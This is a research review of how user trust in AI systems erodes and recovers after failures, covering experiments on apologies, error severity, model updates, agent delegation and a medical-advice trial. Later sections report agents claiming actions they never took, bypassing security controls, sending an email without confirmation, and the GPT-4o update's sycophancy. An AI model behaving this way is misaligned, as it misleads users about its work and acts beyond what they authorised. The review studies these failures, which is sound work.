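Recovery was more gradual in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*. Trust in the language model fell immediately after an error on the third question, then rose along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Participants' reliability ratings for individual answers recovered much faster than their trust in the model. A user may therefore accept the latest answer as good but remain wary of the next one.

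The quick recovery that Kahr and colleagues found seems to conflict with the betting game, in which bets were still low at the end. One likely reason is that a single error in 14 cases can look like bad luck, while five confident errors in a row suggest a faulty system. This is consistent with an experiment described in the World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023), in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and trust was hard to regain after several of them. The measures also differ, because people risk no money when they rate their trust, whereas a player who raises her bet too soon loses money.

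### Apologies, explanations and claims of an update

A system can also try to regain trust with a message about its failure. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested several such messages in two experiments with 150 people each. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified animals in one experiment and shapes in the other. Half were familiar, such as cats and circles. The others were obscure animals or invented shapes, so participants could rarely tell whether the AI was right. The AI was right in 80 per cent of the first ten trials, 20 per cent of the next ten and 80 per cent of the last ten.

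Participants weren't told whether the AI was right, so they used its answers on familiar items to judge how far to trust it on unfamiliar ones. Their odds of agreeing with the AI about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. During the ten bad trials, average trust on a seven-point questionnaire fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals.

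Before the last ten trials, participants saw an apology, a denial of blame, a promise to do better, a claim that the model had been updated, or no message. Better performance alone restored trust only partly. With the claim of an update, final trust was about 0.7 points higher than with no message in both experiments, and higher than before the failures. Final trust was second highest with the apology and lowest with the denial, a difference of 0.55 points for shapes and 0.60 for animals. The differences that Pareek and colleagues report imply that trust was only about 0.3 points higher with the apology than with no message, and this gap is not among their statistically significant results.

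The AI was equally accurate after every message, so the extra trust after the claim of an update did not come from better performance. Telling users about an update gives them a good reason to trust the system more if developers have fixed the fault, but otherwise it could lead users to rely on the system too much.

Explanations may do more than apologies to keep people using a system after it fails. Konopka and Wiesche tested both with 261 people and a chatbot that failed. According to TU Dortmund's summary of the study, apologies and explanations restored stated trust about equally, but people who received explanations were more likely to continue using the chatbot.

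In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 participants compared chatbots' apologies for biased answers, fabrications and factual errors. They generally preferred explanatory apologies to routine or empathic ones, although preferences varied with the context and the person. These preferences are indirect, and therefore weaker, evidence of whether people would trust the chatbot with another task.

Other kinds of information may make less difference. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* compared confidence scores, explanations of the system's capabilities and user feedback, and found no difference in how trust recovered. But the experiment divided 68 participants among the three strategies, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

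Pareek and colleagues restored the AI's accuracy after every message, so their results cannot show what happens when an AI apologises or claims an update and then keeps making mistakes. Testing this would require another group that sees the message while the AI's accuracy stays at 20 per cent. That group's trust might rise briefly and then fall further than it would have without the message, so researchers would need to collect trust ratings throughout the last ten trials.

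## Why equally accurate systems lose different amounts of trust

In the betting game, players bet less with an underconfident AI than the control group did with a normal one, although the underconfident AI was right slightly more often. Something other than the number of errors must have mattered. To find out what, researchers keep the number of errors the same and vary one property of the failure, such as how much harm it could do, when it happened, what went wrong or how easy the task looked. A group that sees no errors helps to measure how much a failure reduces trust in total, but it can't be included in a comparison of equally accurate systems because its system is more accurate than the others.

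### One error in fourteen images

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed each of 364 participants 14 images labeled by an AI. Participants acted as military operators on a battlefield in half the conditions and as moderators protecting teenagers from harmful social media posts in the other half. The AI made either no error or one error, which was severe or mild and came on the first image, the last image or a random one in between. Counting no error as a fourth timing, the two roles, two severities and four timings made 16 conditions.

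Every error was a false alarm, such as a harmless object that the AI labelled as dangerous. A separate group of 117 people had rated 30 candidate errors, so the division into severe and mild did not depend on the researchers' own opinion. The screen showed the right label after each image, which made the error hard to miss. At the end, participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Error on first image | Error at a random point | Error on last image | No error |
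|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

(The paper's text gives 3.35 instead of 3.30 for a mild error on the last image.) Mild errors did not visibly reduce trust at any point. Severe errors did, and one participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". The last column also shows roughly how noisy these averages are, since its two averages differ by 0.14 even though nobody in it saw an error.

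Across all 16 conditions, severity and timing each significantly affected trust, as did their interaction, so the effect of severity depended on timing. But the AI was always right in the error-free conditions and right about 93 per cent of the time in the others. When Freel and colleagues left out the error-free conditions, severity (*p* = 0.043) and timing (*p* = 0.047) only just remained significant, and the interaction did not (*p* = 0.08). The experiment therefore supports the claim that severity changes trust at equal accuracy. The averages also suggest that a severe error does most damage when it comes last, but the experiment does not confirm this.

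Freel and colleagues also conclude that people forgive less when the stakes are high, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Among the military operators, trust was 0.91 points lower after a severe final error than after a mild one, a highly significant gap, while none of the differences among the moderators was significant. However, a result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups differ little, and the direct test of whether the pattern depended on the role was not significant (*p* = 0.58).

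The timing effect has two possible explanations. People may give recent events more weight (recency bias). Or they may react just as strongly to an early error but have time to recover, since participants who saw the error first then saw 13 correct classifications. One participant recalled, "Once it started classifying everything correctly my impression changed". Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by collecting ratings after every image, but not from a single rating at the end.

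Other studies disagree about whether early or late errors do more damage. Kahr and colleagues found that reliance on legal advice fell only when the error came early. Freel and colleagues cite one robot study in which late failures did the most damage and another in which severe early errors did. Testers therefore can't safely assume that late errors are worse. A tester who collects only final ratings should at least randomise task order, or a system may look more trustworthy because its failures happened to come early.

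### Missed commands and wrong answers

Two failures can be equally frequent and still lead users to different conclusions about the system. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 failures from users of assistants such as Alexa and Siri and sorted them into 12 kinds. They then asked 268 other users to imagine one failure of each kind and rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence in the assistant's ability, benevolence and integrity.

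The researchers grouped the 12 kinds by the stage at which the assistant went wrong. Trust in ability averaged 43.6 when it had understood a command but did the wrong thing or nothing, and 49.9 when the problem was in the trigger, the phrase that starts it listening. It would be easy to conclude that wrong actions hurt trust more than trigger problems, but the average for triggers combines very different failures:

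| Failure | Example | Trust in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Listening too long | The user gives up and turns off the lights herself | 38.5 |
| Missed trigger | The assistant ignores a request for a timer | 41.2 |
| No action | The assistant never answers a question about a film's release | 43.2 |
| Wrong action | The assistant gives the wrong closing time for a restaurant | 44.0 |
| False trigger | The assistant interrupts a conference call | 57.9 |
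| Ambiguous request | Asked how old a fighter called Johnny Walker is, the assistant gives the whisky company's founding date | 62.6 |

A missed trigger left slightly less trust than a wrong action. False triggers raised average trust because users minded them much less, as they did the scheduling assistant's false alarms compared with its misses. Baughan and colleagues suggest that people forgive a false trigger because it doesn't stop them from doing what they wanted, and forgive the assistant for misreading an ambiguous request because they blame their own wording. When the assistant keeps listening after the user has finished speaking, the user loses time and gains nothing.

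The ranking of failures changes with the kind of trust being measured. Wrong actions ranked in the middle for ability but lowest for integrity, scoring 53.6 compared with 61.8 for missed triggers. The survey's integrity statement was that the assistant would not harm its users. An assistant that ignores a question about closing times is useless, but one person who was given the wrong closing time drove to the restaurant and found it shut. Measuring only ability would have made the two failures look roughly equal.

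These scores have no baseline, because nobody rated an assistant that had not failed, so they rank the failures without measuring how much each one reduced trust. The failures were also imagined. When the researchers interviewed 12 users, those who had experienced real failures often stopped giving the assistant the task it had failed at, kept using it for other things and tried the task again later. One interviewee had almost given up dictating messages after the assistant kept cutting them short, but would still have trusted it to open a music app. A single question about overall trust could miss how users lose and regain trust in an assistant for a particular task.

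### Slips, freezes and mistakes

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, attached money to a similar comparison. They showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants chose between betting two dollars on the robot and betting them on a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. The researchers made the rating negative if a participant had chosen the coin, so scores ran from −5 to 5. The change in score from before the first video to after it measures the effect of what the robot did:

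| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.40 |
| Freeze: reached for the bottle and stopped for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Mistake: put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos flask in the bin | +0.19 |

The robot failed once in each of these videos, so its accuracy was the same in all of them. The amount of trust lost did not follow the severity of the failure. A slip leaves a bottle standing on the table, while in the thermos mistake the robot throws away something its owner presumably wanted to keep. Participants were betting on whether the robot would manage the bottle next time, and a robot that can lift a stapler into a bin can probably do the same with a bottle. One participant who saw the stapler mistake believed in the robot's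 abilities but was "not so sure it will pick up the right item".

The thermos result also has a simpler explanation, because 42 per cent of those who watched thought the robot had succeeded. Their bets reflect a failure they didn't recognise rather than one they forgave. Violette and colleagues added the stapler and the marker to the experiment after discovering this.

The evidence that the five failures differ is also weak. The overall comparison gave *p* = 0.034, but this rose to 0.068 after correction for the three planned tests, above the study's threshold of 0.05. Only about 30 people viewed each failure. The large gap between slips and the thermos is probably real, but the order of the failures between them could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

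Other participants saw the robot fail and then complete the task in the same video. Their bets did not differ detectably from those of people who saw it succeed on the first try. Everyone then watched two more successes, after which 95 per cent bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video had ended in failure were still a little less confident, averaging 3.88 against 4.58 for the rest. They had also seen one fewer success, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure.

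### Errors on easy tasks

A person who fails an easy problem will usually fail a harder one, so we learn more about a person's ability from an error on an easy problem than from an error on a hard one. If a colleague cannot add 17 and 25, for example, it is reasonable to doubt her calculus. But an AI system can fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks they find hard, a pattern researchers call a *jagged frontier*.

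In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson studied people looking for targets on a screen with the help of an automated aid. Participants trusted the aid less if it had made errors on targets they could easily find themselves, and they disagreed with it more on difficult targets, where they most needed help.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They argue that people therefore treat a failure at an easy task, or a success at a hard one, as highly informative about the system's overall performance. Their registered plan, *Human learning about AI performance* (AEA RCT Registry), defines the difficulty of a maths question as the share of people who got it wrong, with the easiest tenth of questions classed as "easy" and the hardest tenth as "hard". Participants stated the percentage chance that ChatGPT,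 or a randomly chosen person, had answered a question correctly.

In these experiments, projection distorted beliefs in the predicted direction and could lead people to choose poorly about whether to use the AI. But users are right to trust a particular system less after it makes an error on an easy task if such errors go with poor performance elsewhere.

Projection may also apply to the content of answers. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an earlier summary of the research, which describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, which would have received the same correctness score, those less like what a person might be expected to say reduced trust and engagement more.

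*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) offers the most direct equal-accuracy comparison. Participants estimated the accuracy of a program that classified sentences correctly 73 per cent of the time. Their average estimate was 66 per cent when the program's errors fell on sentences that were easy to classify, and 78 per cent when they fell on sentences that were impossible to classify. The gap may arise because obvious errors are easier to remember. Participants may also have been unsure whether the program's answers to the impossible sentences were wrong.

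People who change their beliefs about a system do not always change how they use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid the most they would pay for a chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and participants bought the chance at that price if their bid was at least as high. They therefore did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them, since a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing a good price.

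The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more than errors on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). Participants' belief that AI would be useful to them fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams (*p* = 0.036). When the tool had failed five times, an exploratory analysis found that diagram complexity had a clear effect on the bids of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. People who follow AI more often may already have learned to expect odd failures.

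The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of about five cents, so a large penalty for easy errors is unlikely in this setting. This result does not contradict the sentence experiment, because Anthis and colleagues showed participants a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors, before the bidding. A user who knows that a tool failed three times in ten has less need to rely on how memorable the failures were, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory gets such a summary.

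### From one answer to the next question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference across many subjects. They defined a *human generalisation function*, which describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly once they have seen its answer to another. To estimate this function, they asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their prediction. They collected 18,972 such examples using questions from 79 tests.

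For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. Wrong answers led people to change it more often than right ones did. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to predict when people would revise their beliefs, and its average predicted chance of a revision was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. This fits Guo and Yang's finding that a failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it.

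The generalisations were often wrong. In one example, people saw Llama-2 70B correctly work out how a household divides its income between spending and saving. They became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong.

Such misplaced confidence can make the more capable of two models less accurate in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, a basic model can do only arithmetic, while an advanced model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may give the basic model only arithmetic, which it always gets right. She may also assume that the advanced model can do all of maths because it can do multivariable calculus. If she then gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, a third of its answers will be wrong, and it will disappoint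 her more often than the basic model.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how well eight models matched the beliefs people would form about them. They varied how sure a user must be before relying on a model, using the rule behind the game in *Rel-A.I.*: if a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the user should be at least 99 per cent sure. At a threshold of 50 per cent, GPT-4 matched best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 99 per cent, it matched worst, scoring 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, matched best, scoring 0.392.

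The reversal illustrates the theory well but is weak evidence about today's systems. The differences at the high threshold are tiny and rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The trained predictor supplied the beliefs, and nobody chose what to give the models. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and users' expectations may have changed as much as the models have. A system could still lose trust because its successes encouraged someone to give it the wrong task.

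People may also be slow to learn where a system is weak. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Dhuliawala and colleagues found the same tendency, with participants betting less on trivia questions after the AI had been confidently wrong about maths.

### Do people judge machines more harshly?

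Trust may also depend on who made the error. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is better than the alternative. Participants in their experiments chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it, including many who had also seen it outperform the person.

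Experiments need to compare the system with the user's alternative, because dropping a system after an error is a mistake only if the user then relies on something less accurate. To show that people judge machines more harshly than humans, an experiment also needs a human adviser who makes the same errors.

Later research has qualified the finding. Anthis and colleagues point to studies of *algorithm appreciation*, in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and of *automation bias*, in which they accepted automated advice too readily. They also list conditions that affect reliance, such as whether the task seems objective or subjective, whether the user can override the result, and whether the algorithm is described as a novice or an expert. Freel and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people kept relying on an automatic engine monitor after it had failed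 catastrophically in a simulation.

The diagram experiment offers a rough check on how strongly people react to errors by a current kind of tool. With a reward of 50 cents, a chance of success of 90 per cent is worth 45 cents to someone who cares only about the average payout:

| Failures in ten attempts | Value of a try at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
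| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Four more failures lowered the value of a try by 20 cents but the average bid by only 6 cents. Participants bid well below the value when the tool had failed once, which looks like aversion, but they reacted to further failures much less than the drop in value justified. Neither comparison is exact, because participants had to write the description for the new diagram themselves and may have doubted their own skill, and some people dislike any gamble. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have forgiven a person more easily. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally abandon a system as soon as they see it fail.

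Part of the difference may come from the alternatives participants had. Participants in the forecasting experiments could turn to a person instead, while those in the diagram experiment could only decline to buy a try. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues, who had only their own guesses to fall back on, likewise often followed an assistant they considered unreliable.

### Updates that break familiar tasks

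Users who have learned where a system fails can work around its errors, until a new version fails somewhere else. In 2019, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues proposed a measure of this risk in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Their *compatibility score* is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

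A score of 1 means that the update broke nothing. Consider an old version that gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and two possible updates that each get 88 right:

| | Old version | Disruptive update | Compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 tasks the old version could do | 80 | 70 | 79 |
| Right on the other 20 tasks | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Compatibility score | – | 0.875 | 0.988 |

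Suppose a user has learned exactly which 80 tasks the old version can do. She gives it those without checking the results and does the other 20 herself. If each right answer adds 1 to her utility and each unnoticed error subtracts 5, the old version is worth 80 to her. After the disruptive update, the system gets 10 of her delegated tasks wrong, so its value falls to 70 − 50 = 20. After the compatible update, it gets one wrong, so its value is 79 − 5 = 74. Both updates raised accuracy by eight points, but the disruptive one reduced her utility by 60 and the compatible one by 6.

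She gains nothing from the 18 tasks that the disruptive update newly gets right, because she has no reason to try them. If she notices the new errors, starts checking all 80 results and catches every error, her total recovers only to 70 − 24 = 46, because each check subtracts 0.3. To her, the system has become less reliable, and a developer who looks only at accuracy would have trouble understanding her complaints.

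We can tell little from accuracy alone about which kind of update this is. At most 20 of the 88 right answers can be new successes, so at least 68 must be on tasks the old version also got right. The new version may therefore fail between 0 and 12 tasks that the old one got right, which puts its compatibility score between 0.85 and 1.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with people who used an AI's advice to make simple decisions, such as whether a product was defective. They found that an update that made the AI more accurate could make the person and the AI perform worse together if it conflicted with what the person had learned about the AI's errors. They also proposed training new versions with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, which may reduce accuracy somewhat. These experiments used yes-or-no advice, where a person can learn a simple rule about when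 the AI fails. Chatbot users probably have a vaguer idea of what the chatbot can do, so an update may disrupt fewer habits but also take longer to learn.

Telling users about an update is not enough. If the news raises a user's trust, as it did in Pareek and colleagues' experiments, she may check the system less just when her knowledge of its weaknesses is out of date. A list of the kinds of task on which the new version does worse would help her more.

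The compatibility score gives every task the same weight. The disruptive update does the user no harm if she never delegates the 10 tasks it breaks. But if one of those tasks is paying her rent, that failure may harm her more than the other nine combined. A developer can account for this by weighting each task by how often users delegate it and how much an error would harm them.

For systems whose answers vary from run to run, the score also needs a baseline. If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, independently on each run, comparing two of its runs would give a compatibility score of about 0.8. A score of 0.8 after an update would therefore be no evidence that the update had broken anything.

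## Failures that users miss and failures that tests miss

A user who keeps delegating the same 80 tasks after a disruptive update may trust the system as much as before because she hasn't noticed that it now gets ten of them wrong. In a trust survey, she would look the same as someone whose system had failed harmlessly. To distinguish the two, researchers have to measure separately whether people noticed the failure and what they thought of the system afterwards.

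Suppose half the participants in an experiment notice a failure and lose 2 points of trust each, while the other half notice nothing and lose none. The average loss is 1 point. It would also be 1 point if everyone noticed and lost 1 point each. Making the failure more obvious could double the average loss in the first case but would change nothing in the second. If people who miss a failure lose no trust, then:

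average loss = share who notice × average loss among those who notice

The second factor is hard to estimate. Careful people are more likely to notice a failure, and they may have trusted the system less to begin with, so comparing those who noticed with those who didn't mixes the effect of the failure with differences between people. Researchers can avoid this by randomly choosing which participants to tell about the failure, but people may react differently to being told about an error than to finding it themselves.

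### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Counting the failures that people catch is not enough either, because someone who flags every answer as wrong catches them all. *Signal detection theory* deals with this by using two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of failures that a person flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that she flags. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, measures how well she tells failures from correct outputs:

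*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. Someone who flags answers at random flags wrong and correct answers at the same rate, so their *d*′ is 0.

Suppose Ana and Ben each check 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ |
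|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 |
| Ben | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 |

Ana catches more errors than Ben because she needs less evidence before she flags an answer, but Ben is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This matters for trust erosion because a user who has just seen a failure may become more suspicious of everything. The user's hit rate and false-alarm rate would then both rise while *d*′ stayed the same, and a researcher who recorded only hits would wrongly conclude that the user had learned to spot errors.

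Flags are also less informative when failures are rare. If only 20 answers in 1,000 were wrong and both kept the same rates, about 5 per cent of Ana's flags and 17 per cent of Ben's would be on wrong answers. A user like Ana might reasonably stop checking.

The formula assumes that the evidence for right and wrong answers varies equally, and it gives an infinite result if either rate is 0 or 1, which happens easily when each person sees only a few failures. Asking people to look for errors makes them more watchful than they would be in everyday use. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving participants a "report a problem" button from the start, mixing failures with many correct outputs, and asking direct questions only at the end.

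Few of the trust experiments described so far measured detection this way. Many told participants the right answer after each trial. This works well for studying how people react to failures they know about, but it overstates how often users would react in ordinary use.

Fluent writing may be one reason users miss errors. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features, and wrong but well-written answers passed as credible. The researchers also changed the rating forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the only cause.

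### What people notice when they delegate

Users can inspect even less of an agent's work, since much of it happens out of sight. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies *delegation failures*, in which an agent does not do a task the way the user expects it to. The paper excludes outages and simple inability to do a task, so delegation failures only partly overlap with robustness failures. An agent that meets an error and reports success anyway would be an example of both.

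The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drafted categories of failure by reading posts, then used a language model to look for any they had missed. The final 23 categories include continuing without making progress, ignoring an instruction and reporting actions the agent never took. An automatic classifier found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

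The 2.7 per cent obtained by dividing 4,367 by 163,487 can't be treated as the rate at which agents fail, because someone may give an agent hundreds of tasks and post about only one, probably an unusual or infuriating one, and nobody posts about a failure they haven't noticed. Most of the busiest communities were also about programming, and in a check against human judgements the classifier found only about two-thirds of the failures. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of reported failures over the period, but this could mean either that agents had become better at following them or that people were complaining more about other things.

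Mittal and colleagues used the posts to identify kinds of failure, then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. When first asked to describe a failure from memory, only 36 participants gave a specific delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them. With these prompts, every category was reported by at least one participant. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a category appeared on Reddit was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how many participants had experienced it.

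The scenarios are a better guide to prevalence than posts or unaided memory, but they also cover only failures that people noticed. One of 14 participants reported that an agent had exposed private information. That failure may be rare, or it may have happened to other participants without their knowing.

Participants also rated each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for how easy it would be to notice, and for how willing they would be to delegate again. Across the 23 categories, they tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity, 4.24, and was among the failures they thought hard to notice. If this pattern holds in real use, trust ratings will tend not to reflect the most severe failures.

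The ratings don't establish that a failure's severity affects whether users notice it. Each scenario told participants what the agent had done wrong, so they could only predict whether they would have noticed. They also rated severity and noticeability after reading the same text, and may have rated a hidden failure as more severe because it has longer to do damage. A direct test would plant failures of different severity among successful tasks, then count how many failures participants catch and how many successful tasks they wrongly flag.

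People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe than people who found it plausible but had never experienced it. They also rated it 0.48 points easier to notice and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Experiencing a failure may reassure people or teach them how to limit the damage. But the survey recruited frequent users of agents, so it probably missed people who had given up on agents after a bad failure.

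Willingness to delegate can also hide a loss of utility. One participant rated a failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, but had thrown away the agent's changes, redone the fix by hand and started reviewing every change before accepting it. The participant kept using the agent but spent more effort on checking, which lowers expected utility.

### Delegation regret

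Users may also object to something that an accuracy test would count as a success. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can edit files and send messages from the user's own computer. After each task, the students rated several statements from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
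|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to anyone first, and all 20 students mentioned this in their comments, though many thought the email itself was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for a user's dissatisfaction with an agent that acted beyond what she would have authorised, even though she considers the result successful. A milder case occurred in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without mentioning it.

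Whether the agent exceeded its authority is debatable, since the task was to send an email. One student admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the message. The students may have been objecting to a missing safeguard more than to disobedience. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the lost trust may have come from its quality. The researchers also had no direct ratings of regret and inferred it from comments and from the wish to be asked first.

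That wish was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task, including the assignment check, which the researchers had classed as the highest-stakes task. They suggest that people want to be consulted when an action is irreversible and other people will see it. The experiment can't separate these two properties, and it can't rule out an order effect, because every student did the email task second. The email task was also the only one in which the agent sent anything from the study computer.

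A tester could still act on the finding by keeping separate counts of failed tasks and irreversible actions taken without confirmation. BACKDROP instructed agents never to ask for confirmation, so it could reward the behavior these students disliked.

### Medical advice with and without people

In a randomised trial of medical advice, people failed to recognise good answers as well as bad ones. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two descriptions of a patient with everyday symptoms. Participants named the medical conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever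 they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models. Later they repeated the trial with *simulated users*, language models that they instructed to play the patient and consult the same three models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
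| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. A health service that looked only at the models' own scores would have expected a large benefit from giving them to the public.

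When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations with people. One reason is that people left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Adding typos to a prompt doesn't test for this kind of robustness failure, in which the facts arrive in pieces, or not at all, from someone who doesn't know which of them matter.

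The second loss happened between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7 per cent of these were correct. They therefore did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's conversation, so neither saw the contradiction that might have warned them.

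Neither multiple-choice questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, a model sometimes scored above 80 per cent when people using it scored below 20. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people in the same scenario.

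The trial is strong evidence that a model's score can greatly overstate what people achieve with it. It is weaker evidence about current products, because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A newer model might do better just by asking more questions. Participants were also imagining the symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully or read the answer more carefully. Scoring answers on whether they name "at least one" relevant condition also favours longer lists, which may account for part of the gap between the models and the people. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any medical deployment, which would also show whether the gap has narrowed.

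### A popular update to GPT-4o

Tests can miss problems even when they involve users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and within days users were widely reporting that it had become excessively flattering (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). It praised bad ideas and supported delusions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the model had also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

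The update had generally done well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with everyone else. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests.

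A likely reason for the good A/B test results is that the test measured things that flattery improves, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also started using those ratings as one of the signals for training the model, and high ratings are poor evidence of improvement when a model has been trained to get them. OpenAI's early assessment is that the ratings probably made the model more agreeable, but it had made several other changes at the same time.

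Users can only rate what they see in one conversation. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant may feel they got a good answer. They would have to submit several bad plans, or see other people's screenshots, to discover that the model gives everyone this praise. Naveed and Fain's participants were also more satisfied with the more compliant version of a model.

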